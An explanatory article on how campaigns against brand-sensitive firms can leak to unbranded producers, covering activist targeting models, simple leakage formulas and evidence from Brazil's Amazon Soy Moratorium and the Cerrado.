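# Leakage beyond brand-sensitive firms: how far campaigns against companies reach, from soy and palm oil to AI labs

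## How pressure on companies works, and how activity can escape it

Campaigners who want to stop an environmental harm can lobby a government to forbid it. They can also put pressure on the companies that cause the harm, finance it or buy the resulting products, trying to make it more trouble for them to continue than to stop. Environmental groups have pressured oil companies, food makers that use palm oil, and traders who buy soy from newly cleared rainforest. Campaigners have begun to do the same with AI companies.

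The usual objection is that such pressure affects only a *brand-sensitive firm*, one that loses customers, investors or staff when the public links it to harm. A producer without a brand can carry on, or even take over the business that the brand-sensitive firm gives up. Researchers have measured how often this happens in several industries and how much of a campaign's benefit it cancels. They mostly call it leakage, but in ordinary talk that word covers several different situations, some of which are not leakage.

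### Politics without a government

Political economists call this way of working *private politics*. Baron's *Private Politics* (2003), a follow-up to his *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), defines it as conflict and its resolution without reliance on law or government. The definition covers the bargaining that ends a campaign and the work of maintaining any agreement the parties reach. It therefore includes both the Amazon Soy Moratorium, soy traders' 2006 agreement not to buy soy from newly cleared Amazon land, and the protests that came before it.

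A small campaign against Coca-Cola shows how pressure on a company works. In 2000 Greenpeace objected to the company's use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases, as refrigerant in its dispensing machines. Greenpeace made a poster showing Coca-Cola's own polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola, which was sponsoring the Sydney Olympics that summer, announced that it would eliminate the gases from its refrigeration by the next Games, in 2004. As Baron (2003) points out in *Going Head to Head*, Greenpeace could instead have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban.

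Stories like this may not be typical. Baron warns that the boycotts people remember are mostly the ones that worked, and suspects that complete records would show that most boycotts fail. But a count of failures would understate the effect of private politics, because some companies that nobody has campaigned against change their policies to avoid becoming targets, much as Congress rewrites bills it expects the president to veto.

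### Why campaigners pick visible firms

According to Baron, a good target sells consumers a product they can easily replace with a rival's. It helps if the company operates in several countries, because anger in one can reduce its sales in another. Shell was such a target in 1995, when its British arm planned to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure of about 14,500 tons, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied the structure with journalists alongside. By June, Shell's sales at German petrol stations had dropped 20 to 30%, and 40% in some areas, and the company abandoned the plan. A machine tool maker is much less vulnerable because it sells only to other businesses.

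Visibility alone isn't enough for a campaign to succeed, though. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott over its dealings with black-owned businesses. Beer drinkers can switch brands as easily as motorists can, but the company had a respectable record on minority employment, publicised it city by city, and outlasted him.

Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned the choice of target into a model. The activist demands that a firm raise its practices from their present level, x₀, to a better one, x_D. It promises a reward r if the firm complies (public praise, say) and threatens a harm h if the firm refuses. Better practice lowers the firm's profit π, so a firm that weighs the offer will accept when

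π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

Some firms are recalcitrant and refuse any terms. The activist can't tell in advance whether a firm is recalcitrant or responsive, and assigns a probability p to it being responsive. A threat costs the activist money only when the firm is recalcitrant and the activist has to carry it out.

When Baron and Diermeier put simple functions into the model, the activist's best threat is proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that the firm will respond. A firm with an 80% chance of responding should face a threat four times as heavy as a firm with a 50% chance. The improvement demanded also shrinks with the square of what each step costs the firm, so if that cost doubles, the activist asks for a quarter as much. This is sensible for a group with a small budget, but it directs pressure towards firms that yield readily and can afford to. The firms left alone will tend to be those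 most attached to the harmful activity, so nobody should expect them to behave like the firms that signed.

Which firm activists target may also depend on how firms in the industry compete. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, a book chapter, models a choice between two targets. When the rivals' products are clearly different, activists in the model tend to pick the firm more inclined to regulate itself, such as the market leader, but when rivals sell an interchangeable commodity and watch each other closely, activists tend to pick the firm less inclined to do so.

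Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, made one of the first attempts to test such ideas on data, using US campaigns from 1988 to 2003. Researchers now have a much larger source in the records of Sigwatch, a consultancy that tracks what non-governmental organisations (NGOs) publish about companies. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026), in *NGO Activism*, used these records to study 2,512 campaigns by 731 NGOs against 523 US firms between 2010 and 2021. The median target had a market value of about $75 billion. A quarter of the targets were worth less than $22 billion, which is still large for a company but shows that campaigners don't target only the very largest.

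Their study also found that environmental and social proposals were more successful when NGOs launched campaigns in the months before a company's annual meeting, while shareholders could still vote. Campaigns on the day of the meeting mostly gained attention. The effect was strongest where ownership was moderately concentrated, which Fioretti and colleagues read as a sign that NGOs help mid-sized shareholders act together. By that reasoning, this sort of campaign would have little influence on a company with a single controlling owner.

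Geography further limits which companies face campaigns. Hatte and Koenig (2020), in *The Geography of NGO Activism against Multinational Corporations*, found that NGOs are 3.45 times more likely to attack a domestic firm than a foreign one, and that foreign firms draw 1.63 times more campaigns if their home country shares a language with the NGO's. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, 75% of campaigns against foreign firms concerned something the firm had done in the NGO's own country. The working paper also counts 962 NGOs in the United States that published at least one campaign between 2010 and 2015, compared with 68 in Brazil, 27 in Indonesia and 20 in China. Sigwatch is a European firm and may well miss groups that publish in Indonesian or Chinese, but it would have to miss a great many to explain a gap this large.

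### From the brand to the supplier

Most forest clearing happens on land whose owners are unknown to shoppers. Campaigners reach these owners through what the literature calls secondary targeting, in which they attack a consumer-facing company for harm that its suppliers cause. In 2010 Greenpeace campaigned against Nestlé over the palm oil in its products. Nestlé ended its partnership with Sinar Mas, Indonesia's largest palm oil producer, and promised to remove products linked to deforestation from its supply chains (Brécard and Chiroleu-Assouline, 2020, *The Market for "Harmful Component-Free" Products under Pressure from the NGOs*).

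Campaigns against brands reach farms and factories through the rules that brands set for their suppliers. The brand writes a code and sends auditors to check compliance, and the supplier has to choose between changing its practices and losing a customer. Bartley reports in *Rules without Rights* that by 2014 all of the world's 25 most valuable brands had such rules on labour or the environment. The effect of a rule depends on the supplier's alternatives. A factory that sells most of its output to one brand has to take the rule seriously, but a farm can ignore it if any trader will buy its crop.

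Even suppliers that respond to pressure may change only some of their practices. Yue Yuen, the world's largest maker of athletic shoes, produces for Nike, Adidas and Reebok. According to Bartley, its managers in south China at first falsified records and coached workers for audits. Under continued scrutiny, they replaced toxic adhesives and treated staff less harshly. But in 2014, more than 40,000 workers went on strike for ten days after discovering that the company had not paid its legally required social insurance contributions.

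Some campaigners have had high hopes for this mechanism. Jason Clay of the conservation group WWF argued that 300 to 500 companies control at least 70% of the trade in the 15 most significant commodities, and that if those companies change, "then the rest will happen automatically". Bartley studied forests and factories in Indonesia and China and concluded that this hope is misplaced, and that private rules have mostly failed because their results depend so much on the government and politics of the place.

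### Gap, reshuffling and leakage

*Coverage* is the share of a market's production or purchases handled by firms that have accepted a commitment. The *coverage gap* is whatever the commitment never applied to. *Reshuffling* happens when clean goods go to committed buyers and dirty goods go to everyone else, while production stays the same. *Leakage* is an increase in harmful activity outside a commitment that happens because the commitment restricted it inside.

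**Toy example 1: re-sorting.** Suppose a market has 100 units, 30 dirty (grown on newly cleared land, for instance) and 70 clean. All sell at the same price, and buyers can tell clean from dirty. Some buyers then commit to buying only clean goods.

Suppose the committed buyers want 50 units and the uncommitted buyers want the other 50. The committed buyers fill their orders from the 70 clean units, and the uncommitted buyers take the remaining 20 clean units and all 30 dirty ones. The committed companies can truthfully report that their supply is free of deforestation, but no farmer has changed anything and there is as much deforestation as before.

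Now suppose the uncommitted buyers want only 10 units. The committed buyers want 90 but can find only 70 clean ones. The uncommitted buyers may take some clean units too, so at most 10 dirty units still sell at the old price, leaving at least 20 unsold. The dirty producers may clean up to serve the committed buyers, who are 20 units short, or they may quit, and either would reduce the harm. They may also cut their price until the uncommitted buyers take more.

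The commitment leaves dirty units unsold only once uncommitted demand falls below the dirty supply, which in this market happens when coverage passes 70%. If companies handling exactly Clay's 70% of the trade all kept their promises, every dirty unit could still find a buyer. In a dirtier market the threshold is lower. With 60 dirty units out of 100, any coverage above 40% leaves some of them unsold. A coverage figure therefore means little without the share of production that was dirty to begin with.

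Leakage is a stronger claim than a gap or a reshuffle because it implies a cause. In *Leakage and boosting effects in environmental governance*, Bastos Lima, Persson and Meyfroidt (2019) use the word only when an intervention causes a change for the worse in the same thing it targeted, such as deforestation.

A gap by itself meets none of these. Suppose farmers outside a commitment cleared 40 square kilometres a year before it began and clear 50 now. If demand for their crop grew by a quarter over the same period, about 50 would have been expected anyway, and there may be no leakage. Leakage can also occur while clearing outside the commitment falls. If clearing fell from 40 to 35 but would have fallen to 30 without the commitment, 5 square kilometres of it is leakage. Measuring leakage therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without the commitment, which a map of where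 the commitment doesn't apply can't provide.

### The ways out

The easiest way for a supplier to escape the pressure is to change buyers. If the new buyer pays the same price, the result is pure reshuffling, as in the toy market, and the campaign makes things on the ground neither better nor worse.

Production can also move to another region. A farming company that meets restrictions in one place may make its next investment elsewhere. Bastos Lima and colleagues expect more of this where labour and capital move easily, land is available elsewhere, people have few ways to earn a living outside farming, and owners have not invested too much in the original site.

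Leakage can occur even if no covered firm moves. When a commitment takes supply off the market, the price rises, and expansion becomes worthwhile for producers who have never heard of the campaign. Input prices can have the same effect, since restrictions on land tend to make other inputs, such as labour, cheaper for anyone still free to use them. The size of the effect depends on how far price changes spread, and on how much of the shortfall buyers absorb by consuming less or farmers make up by raising yields on existing fields. This route is the hardest to document because an investigator can trace a farm's crop to a port but can't observe how much of the farm's expansion a higher price caused.

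Fioretti and colleagues cite research by Duchin and others in which companies responded to environmental pressure by reallocating assets without changing the underlying conduct. If a company sells a polluting plant and the plant runs as before, its pollution moves to the buyer's account and the total stays the same. This is 100% leakage when measured by company, though measuring by plant would show no change. If the new owner runs the plant harder or longer than the seller would have, total harm rises.

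Goods can also be *laundered*, passing from a non-compliant producer through a compliant one to a committed buyer. For example, a rancher who has cleared forest sells calves to a neighbour with clean papers, and the neighbour sells the grown cattle to the slaughterhouse. In *Making a Difference?*, a study of 169 campaigns over deforestation in Brazil, Oberthür notes that suppliers one step removed from the buyer often escape the rules. Laundered goods stay in the committed supply chain, so part of the apparent reduction there is not real, and no matching rise appears outside it.

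### How much leaks through prices

A simple theory of the price route shows why coverage matters so much. The *leakage rate* is the rise in harm outside a commitment divided by the fall in harm inside it.

**Toy example 2: prices.** A market produces 100 units, all equally harmful. Firms with a share s of the output accept a commitment and cut their production by a fixed amount. The price rises until the market clears again, which happens partly because outsiders produce more and partly because buyers make do with less. Write e for the outsiders' supply elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%, and d for the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut back. For each 1% on the price, outsiders add e(1 − s) units and buyers give up d units. The two together have to fill the hole that the commitment left, so the outsiders' part of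 it is

leakage = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + d].

If outsiders' supply elasticity (e) is 0.5 and buyers' demand elasticity (d) is 0.3, leakage at 40% coverage is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. For example, if the committed firms withdraw 6 units from a market of 100, the price rises 10%, outsiders add 3 units, replacing half of what was withdrawn, and buyers purchase 3 fewer. At 90% coverage, with the same elasticities, leakage is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%, because few outsiders remain to respond and most of the adjustment has to come from buyers.

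Leakage depends on how strongly outsiders and buyers respond, as well as on coverage. If outsiders respond twice as strongly (e = 1), leakage at 40% coverage rises from 50% to 67%. If buyers respond twice as strongly instead (d = 0.6), it falls to 33%. Outsiders who have to clear land or build capacity need time, so e probably grows over the years, and an early estimate of leakage may be too low.

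The formula depends on strong assumptions: every unit does the same harm wherever it comes from, all goods sell at one price, and the cut is small enough for elasticities to describe the response. It also depends on committed firms holding the rest of their output fixed when the price rises, although in reality some would expand whatever production their pledge still allows.

Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derived a slightly more general version for forests that a conservation programme closes to logging:

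L = 100 × e × C_N / {[e − E(1 + N)] × C_R}.

L is leakage in percent, and E is the demand elasticity, which is negative. N is the ratio of timber supply from the reserved forest to supply from everywhere else, and C_N and C_R are the carbon lost or saved per unit of harvest outside and inside the reserve. When C_N equals C_R and N is written as s/(1 − s), this reduces to the toy formula. In their setting the whole reserved forest leaves the market, so they need no assumption about how the remaining covered supply responds. With a supply elasticity of 1, a demand elasticity of −1 and N at 0.10, leakage is about 47%.

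The carbon terms drop the assumption of equal harm, which can change the estimated benefit. If forests outside the reserve lose twice as much carbon per log as those inside, a leakage rate of 50% becomes 100% and the programme saves no carbon overall. Displaced activity can also do less harm than the activity it replaces. Murray and colleagues cite a study by Wu of the Conservation Reserve Program, under which the US government retires farmland from production. Other land brought into farming replaced about 20% of the retired acres but offset only 9 to 14% of the environmental benefit.

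The smaller the intervention, the larger the proportion that leaks, a result that Murray and colleagues stress is counterintuitive. In the toy market, as coverage shrinks towards zero, leakage climbs towards e/(e + d), or 62.5%. When one small firm gives something up, the amount is tiny, but nearly the whole market is available to replace it. If a campaign recruits firms one at a time, each recruit therefore does more good than the one before, and the earliest look worst.

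Murray and colleagues estimated leakage from under 10% to over 90% across different forest carbon programmes and regions of the United States. A presentation for EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, cites work by Wear and Murray on the cuts in federal timber harvests in the Pacific Northwest. Logging elsewhere replaced 84% of the lost timber, though the share for carbon may differ. These are all public programmes. They show that leakage through prices happens and can be large, but the percentages don't carry over to campaigns against brands, because a campaign differs from a logging ban in who complies and how strictly.

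### When standards spread instead

Pressure can also reduce harm among firms and places it did not target. Bastos Lima and colleagues call this a *boosting effect*. They cite De Andrade and Chagas, who found that after Brazil's government blacklisted municipalities with high deforestation, clearing also fell in neighbouring municipalities that were not on the list. Farmers may also copy a practice once someone nearby has shown that it is profitable, as happened with organic dairy farming.

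Companies often act because they fear being the next target. In Baron and Diermeier's model, several potential targets can end up in a race to the top, each improving a little more than its rivals so that the activist will choose someone else. Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, studied the 350 largest British firms and found that companies improve their environmental performance after activists attack others in their industry. The firms that responded were in the middle of their industry's ranking. Amer and Bonardi explain this as a trade-off, since improving reduces the damage from a future attack but also makes a firm a more attractive target.

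BP broke with other oil companies in 1997 by taking climate change seriously. When Greenpeace and others launched a boycott of Esso in 2001, their website contrasted Esso with companies like BP. But BP's green image also became a reason to attack it. A Greenpeace campaigner told a newspaper that the brand gave them the impetus to hold the company to its implicit promises.

All of this evidence on companies concerns firms that have a reputation to protect. The 350 largest British firms are very different from an unbranded palm oil mill, and a producer that campaigners are unlikely to name has little reason to fear being the next target. Boosting among prominent companies and leakage to obscure ones could easily happen at the same time.

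### Leakage into the comparison group

To find out what a commitment achieved, researchers usually compare places or firms it covered with similar ones it didn't. They use the change in the uncovered group to estimate what would have happened without the commitment. Leakage makes this estimate unreliable, because displaced activity is likely to move to the uncovered group.

Suppose two regions each do 100 units of harm a year. A commitment cuts harm in region A to 80, but half of the reduction moves to region B, where harm rises to 110. The true benefit is 10 units. An evaluator who uses B as the comparison group would add A's fall of 20 to B's rise of 10 and credit the commitment with 30 units, three times the true benefit. More leakage raises this estimate while reducing the true benefit. When the two groups are the same size and all displaced activity lands in the comparison group, the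 estimate is (1 + L)/(1 − L) times the true benefit, where L is the leakage rate. At the high-coverage case's 14% leakage rate, the estimate is still about a third too high.

Reshuffling can distort a comparison of supply chains even more. Suppose the market with 30 dirty units is split evenly between committed and uncommitted buyers, and 30% of each side's goods are dirty at the start. After the re-sorting, the committed buyers have no dirty units and the uncommitted buyers have 30 out of 50, or 60%. The committed side has improved by 60 percentage points relative to the other, with no benefit to the forest. Boosting makes the comparison understate the benefit instead. If the commitment in A also lowers B from 100 to 95, the comparison shows a benefit of 15 when the true benefit is 25.

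A more distant comparison region that shares neither farmers nor buyers with A would stay at 100 and give an estimate of 20, which is the correct figure for the change inside A. This estimate still leaves out the 10 units that moved to B, and a researcher has to measure B separately to count them.

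## Soy in Brazil: the Amazon moratorium and the Cerrado

Researchers have tried to make both measurements, inside and outside the commitment, for soy in Brazil. The moratorium applied only in the Amazon. The neighboring *Cerrado*, a savanna about half the Amazon's size, already had eight times as much land under soy when the traders signed. If the moratorium pushed clearing elsewhere, the Cerrado is the obvious place to look for it.

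### How the traders came to sign

Most soy becomes feed for chickens, pigs and other animals, and a few large trading companies ship it from farms to feed makers. In 2006 Greenpeace's report *Eating Up the Amazon* linked three of these traders, the American companies Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to rainforest clearing. According to the Bren School at the University of California, Santa Barbara, soy had spread over more than 1,600 square kilometres of recently cleared forest in the previous year. Few shoppers could have named a soy trader, so Greenpeace also involved companies they did know, such as McDonald's.

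Brandão, Cardoso and Garrett (2025), in *Why has the Brazilian Cerrado been left behind by voluntary environmental policies?*, interviewed 26 people who took part in the negotiations over soy or followed them closely. The traders among them said they had feared for their reputation in Europe, which was then buying 64% of Brazil's soymeal exports and 38% of its soybean exports. Cargill was also building facilities at the river port of Santarém, and a link to deforestation threatened the plan to ship soy from there. The traders had no maps of their own to counter Greenpeace's.

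In July 2006 their two trade associations announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. They renewed the ban repeatedly and made it indefinite in 2016. They also moved the cut-off date for clearing from 2006 to 2008, to match a revision of the Forest Code, the law on how much native vegetation a landowner may clear. *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that farmers nearly tripled the Amazon's soy area under the agreement, before most traders withdrew from it early in 2026.

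The associations' members bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy. Robert Heilmayr, who led the best-known study of the moratorium's effects, counts this near-unanimity among its strengths in UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon*. In the previous section's toy market, the outcome depended on whether the dirty supply exceeded uncommitted demand. Here, uncommitted buyers took about 10% of the crop. The Amazon had roughly 14,000 square kilometres of soy, and the fields cut from forest in that one year before the campaign equalled about 11% of that area. At that pace, a single year's clearing was enough to meet the uncommitted buyers' entire demand.

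### Checking the fields

A working group of traders, NGOs and government agencies enforced the ban. Every year it mapped the soy in municipalities that grew a lot of it, usually more than 50 square kilometres, and compared the map with the government's satellite record of deforestation. Where new soy overlapped with recent clearing, analysts examined more detailed images and inspectors visited the farm. A public registry of property boundaries helped them identify the owner. The group then put the farm on a list that traders had to consult before buying.

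By 2020 the group had found only 643 square kilometres of soy that broke the rules, or 1.4% of the soy grown in the Amazon. Buyers who hadn't committed to the moratorium could have taken several times as much. Farmers evidently didn't want to depend on those buyers, perhaps because soy from a field cleared after the cut-off date would always break the rules.

The ban had a large loophole, though, because it applied to fields rather than whole farms. Unearthed pointed out in *'Deforestation-free' soya in UK, EU still linked to Amazon destruction* (2022) that a soy farmer could clear forest for cattle, cotton or maize and still sell soy from older fields as deforestation-free.

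### Two counts of the forest saved

Deforestation in the Amazon was already falling before 2006, and the government had tightened enforcement there, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the moratorium's effect. To isolate that effect, Heilmayr and his colleagues (2020) used the fact that the moratorium applied only on the Amazon side of the boundary with the Cerrado and mattered mainly on land where soy will grow. They used satellite maps and a grid of points two kilometres apart to track which of about 279,000 forested points lost their trees in each year from 2002 to 2016.

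In the Amazon, the yearly deforestation rate fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on unsuitable land. Some of that might have happened without the moratorium, since crop prices also dropped in the late 2000s, which would have discouraged soy farmers everywhere. But the Cerrado had the same prices and no moratorium, and there the equivalent gap was only 0.42 points. The difference between the two regions is 0.56 points. The study's full calculation, which also adjusts for differences between municipalities, states and years, gives 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32. Economists call this method a *triple difference* because it compares before with after, soy-suitable land with other land, and the Amazon with the Cerrado.

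The moratorium reduced deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land by an estimated 35% over the decade to 2016, saving about 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000.

Deforestation fell mainly where someone could catch offenders. It dropped by about 1.5 percentage points a year on land that the working group monitored and whose boundaries the owner had registered. The team found no clear drop on land that was neither monitored nor registered, although the traders' promise applied there too. So a 90% share of purchases overstates how much of the Amazon the moratorium effectively covered.

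In *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness*, Gollnow, Cammelli and colleagues (2022) estimated a much smaller total area of forest saved. They traced traders' soy back to the municipalities that grew it and found that, where signatories controlled the market, the moratorium cut the direct conversion of forest to soy by 57% between 2006 and 2015. This percentage is higher than the earlier 35%, but it represents only 2,300 square kilometres, which the University of Cambridge compares to the size of Oxfordshire. The moratorium reduced total clearing in the Brazilian Amazon by 1.6%.

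The totals differ mostly because the teams counted different kinds of clearing. Gollnow and colleagues counted forest that became a soy field within five years. Heilmayr's team counted all clearing on land where soy could grow, including forest that became pasture and stayed pasture. The percentages imply that, without the moratorium, farmers would have converted about 4,000 square kilometres of forest directly to soy in the municipalities that Gollnow and colleagues studied, while all clearing in Heilmayr's larger area would have reached about 51,000 square kilometres. Even a perfect ban on direct conversion could therefore have saved only a small part of the 18,000 square kilometres. If that estimate is right, most of the forest was saved because people who weren't about to plant soy also cleared less.

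Rausch and colleagues suggest that a rule about soy could also stop ranchers from clearing forest, because it affects the price of land. Soy farmers pay the most for land, and some ranchers and speculators clear forest in the hope of selling to them later. Once the moratorium barred soy from newly cleared land, that land lost its best-paying buyers. This is plausible, and Heilmayr's team found that clearing also fell on registered properties with soy-suitable land, whatever the owners grew. But the larger total still depends on the comparison with the Cerrado, whereas direct conversion of forest to soy is visible on maps. Even the low end of that total's range, 9,000 square kilometres, is more than twice all the direct conversion that Gollnow and colleagues would have expected.

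In a University of São Paulo dissertation, *Expansão da soja na Amazônia brasileira*, Pede (2021) found that the moratorium had no statistically significant effect on clearing for soy, although soy did expand in the Amazon over land already used for something else.

### Looking for the clearing next door

Because the Cerrado is Heilmayr's comparison group, any leakage into it would inflate his estimate, so his team looked for signs of it. If soy farmers had moved across the boundary between the Amazon and the Cerrado, clearing should have increased more on soy land near the boundary than on soy land further away, and it didn't. Clearing also didn't increase in the more distant soy frontiers, relative to land there that was unsuitable for soy. Within the Amazon, it didn't increase in unmonitored areas relative to the Cerrado. Soy farmers also didn't clear more land for other purposes, although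 the rules let them.

But each of these tests compares one place with another, so it can only detect leakage that is greater in one of them. If a higher soy price led farmers all over Brazil to clear a little more land, deforestation would rise by a similar amount in all the groups and the tests would show no leakage. Heilmayr and his colleagues acknowledge this, don't rule out distant or indirect leakage, and make no claim about deforestation worldwide.

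Moffette and Gibbs (2021), in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, found that soy had moved. They assumed that farmers who gave up on the Amazon would look for land nearby, so displacement would be strongest near the boundary between the Amazon and the Cerrado. After 2006, soy in the Cerrado did spread most near that boundary, mainly over old pasture.

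*Environmental Policies, Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage* (Moffette and Gibbs, 2017), an earlier draft of the same work, estimates that in the state of Mato Grosso, soy within 100 kilometres of the Amazon grew by 31%, or about 8,500 square kilometres, relative to soy further away. That looks high given the draft's own averages. Between 2005 and 2013, the soy area rose from 125 to 146 hectares per thousand in the nearer zone and from 110 to 123 in the further one. Across the whole nearer zone, that rise comes to about 4,600 square kilometres, so the estimate can hold only if soy there would have shrunk without the moratorium. The percentage comes from a regression on a logarithm-like scale, on which a small patch of soy in a previously empty square counts as a large increase.

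However much soy moved, the draft found no sign that the moratorium caused extra deforestation near the boundary. On the definition used here, that isn't leakage of deforestation, but it would be if the ranchers who gave up the pasture went on to clear forest somewhere else. Moffette and Gibbs found more clearing near the boundary only after slaughterhouses signed separate agreements about cattle, three years after the moratorium.

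### Simulating the leakage that nobody can see

Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) simulated the diffuse kind of leakage in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*. Their model divides the world economy into 11 regions that produce and trade 18 kinds of goods. Within Brazil, it separates the Amazon, the Cerrado and the rest of the country, and splits each into land with and without a commitment. Landowners in the model clear forest, switch pasture to crops or change crops according to what pays best.

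The team first ran the model from 2011 to 2016 without any commitment, which meant removing the moratorium that was in force during those years. They then ran the same years again with all conversion of forest to farmland blocked in municipalities where committed traders bought at least 75% of the exported soy. With less new farmland available, land rents and crop prices rise. Some farmers respond by producing more on the land they have, and others clear forest where the commitment doesn't apply. The difference in forest area between the two runs is the effect of the commitment.

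With the moratorium alone, the restricted municipalities kept 4,090 square kilometres of forest that they would otherwise have lost. But landowners cleared an extra 1,040 square kilometres in unrestricted parts of the Amazon, 670 in the Cerrado and 440 elsewhere in Brazil, which cancelled 53% of the saving. Clearing abroad cancelled another 3%, leaving a net saving of about 1,800 square kilometres worldwide.

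Villoria and colleagues also tried wider commitments. In one run, traders kept the global pledges they had made by 2019. In others, every company exporting soy to the European Union, or to either the EU or China, refused soy from newly cleared land.

| Commitment in the model | Share of Brazil's soy area covered | Share of Brazil's forest covered | Leakage within Brazil | Leakage abroad | Forest saved worldwide, after leakage (km²) |
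|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium alone | 10% | 10% | 53% | 3.3% | 1,800 |
| Moratorium and traders' global pledges | 27% | 13% | 47% | 3.0% | 2,880 |
| Moratorium and all exporters to the EU | 52% | 15% | 43% | 2.9% | 3,980 |
| Moratorium and all exporters to the EU or China | 55% | 16% | 43% | 2.9% | 4,170 |

The abstract rounds these results to 43–50% within Brazil and under 3% across borders, though the moratorium alone is slightly above both. Leakage falls as coverage grows, as the price formula in the previous section would predict, but slowly. The widest commitment covers more than five times as much soy as the moratorium, but its leakage is only ten percentage points lower, because most of Brazil's forest is outside the municipalities where these traders dominate. Even in the last row of the table, landowners can still clear 84% of that forest.

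Little of the clearing moves to other countries, because Brazilian soy competes mainly with American soy. Brazil and the United States both sell most of their soy to China, while Bolivia and Paraguay sell mainly to Europe. When Brazil produces less, Chinese buyers turn to American farmers. In the model, those farmers plant the extra soy on existing farmland, and the United States loses less than two square kilometres of forest. Villoria and colleagues warn that American prairies and wetlands, which the model doesn't count as forest, might be damaged instead.

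Some of the model's assumptions strongly affect its results. It treats a municipality as fully compliant once committed traders handle 75% of its soy exports, and as unrestricted below that. Nobody knows the real threshold. If 50% is enough, the traders' global pledges protect municipalities with 48% of Brazil's soy instead of 27%. The team tested several thresholds and found a net gain for the world's forests at each one.

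The modelled moratorium is also stricter than the real one because it stops clearing for cattle as well as for soy. That assumption fits Heilmayr's finding better than Gollnow's. The modelled saving before leakage, about 820 square kilometres a year, is close to the low end of Heilmayr's range and roughly three times Gollnow's total.

The runs with European or Chinese import rules assume that a trader who sells to a regulated market has to clean up its entire supply. If traders instead reshuffled their sales, sending clean soy to Europe and the rest to less demanding customers, the savings would shrink, as Villoria and colleagues acknowledge. The team also made assumptions about how productive newly cleared land is and how much farmers raise yields when prices rise. They varied these and got similar results.

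The simulation and the studies that compared places and found no displaced clearing could both be right. The simulated 670 square kilometres over five years is about 130 a year, spread over a savanna that was losing more than 10,000 a year by the early 2020s. A comparison of near and far parts of the Cerrado could easily miss a change of around 1%. The satellite studies make a big, local surge of displaced clearing unlikely, but the model suggests that a thin, widespread increase could still cancel half the benefit. If the model's leakage rate applied to Heilmayr's 18,000 square kilometres, about 8,000 would remain. That figure deserves little weight because it combines an uncertain measurement with a simulated percentage, but it gives a rough idea of how much the benefit depends on leakage that nobody has observed.

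### How much of the Cerrado's loss is leakage

Brandão and colleagues estimate that soy replaced about 35,000 square kilometres of native vegetation in the Cerrado between 2000 and 2021, more than three times as much as in the Amazon. They also cite a model by Villoria and colleagues in which 16.4% of the clearing avoided in the Amazon moved to the Cerrado. The clearing avoided was much smaller than the Cerrado's losses, so the model implies that the moratorium caused far less than 16.4% of those losses.

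Clearing for soy removed an average of about 1,600 square kilometres of the Cerrado's native vegetation a year over those two decades, while the model estimates displaced clearing there at about 130 square kilometres a year. Even if all of the displaced clearing was for soy, it made up roughly a twelfth of the total. The two figures cover different years and define native vegetation differently, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. But most of the clearing appears to reflect a gap in the moratorium's coverage. The Cerrado was Brazil's main soy region long before 2006, and farmers there continued clearing land that the moratorium had never covered.

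### Pledges without enforcement

Since 2014 the big traders have closed part of this gap, at least in principle, by making their own *zero-deforestation commitments*, pledges not to buy goods from recently cleared land anywhere in the world. Zu Ermgassen, Ayre and colleagues checked these pledges against trade records in *Using supply chain data to monitor zero deforestation commitments* (2020). They traced shipments from the ports back to the municipalities that grew the soy, and attributed a share of the recent clearing there to each trader in proportion to how much of the crop it exported.

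Companies with such pledges exported 46.5% of the Cerrado's traded soy in 2017, up from none in 2013. Only Cargill, Bunge and ADM had made their pledges early enough to assess, and none of the three had reduced its exposure to deforestation in the Cerrado relative to the market. This finding is preliminary because it rests on only two or three years of data. The method also can't distinguish between farms in the same municipality, so it wouldn't detect a trader dropping farms that cleared land and buying from their neighbours instead. But if the dropped farms then sold to another trader, the switch would only have changed who bought their soy.

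The pledges gave farmers little reason to stop clearing land. Unlike the moratorium, none of them set a cut-off date in the past, so a farmer could clear land and still expect to sell the soy. Bunge reported that in 2017/18 it flagged 98 farms for deforestation and suspended nine.

Counting company by company can also hide where soy comes from. Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus bought mostly from older soy regions, where little was left to clear. But in 2009 they set up a joint venture, ALZ Grãos, to buy in Matopiba, the Cerrado's newest soy frontier. Counting its purchases as theirs makes Amaggi's exposure to deforestation in 2017 five times as high and Louis Dreyfus's ten times as high. The venture is years older than either company's pledge, so they can't have set it up to get around those pledges, but it shows how easily a firm's record can depend on whether its joint ventures are counted.

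Traders and importing countries without commitments accounted for a growing share of soy-related clearing over the period. The trade data can't show whether this was due to leakage or reshuffling, or just to rising demand from China, which bought 64% of Brazil's soy exports in 2017.

Later pledges raised the coverage. According to a summary by TABLE, a platform on food and land use, Gollnow and colleagues found that seven companies had made pledges covering 66% of the Cerrado's soy, but none had fully carried them out. If the pledges had been as effective as the moratorium was from 2006 to 2015, clearing for soy in the Cerrado would have been 46% lower, though more than half of the forest suitable for soy would still have been unprotected by them.

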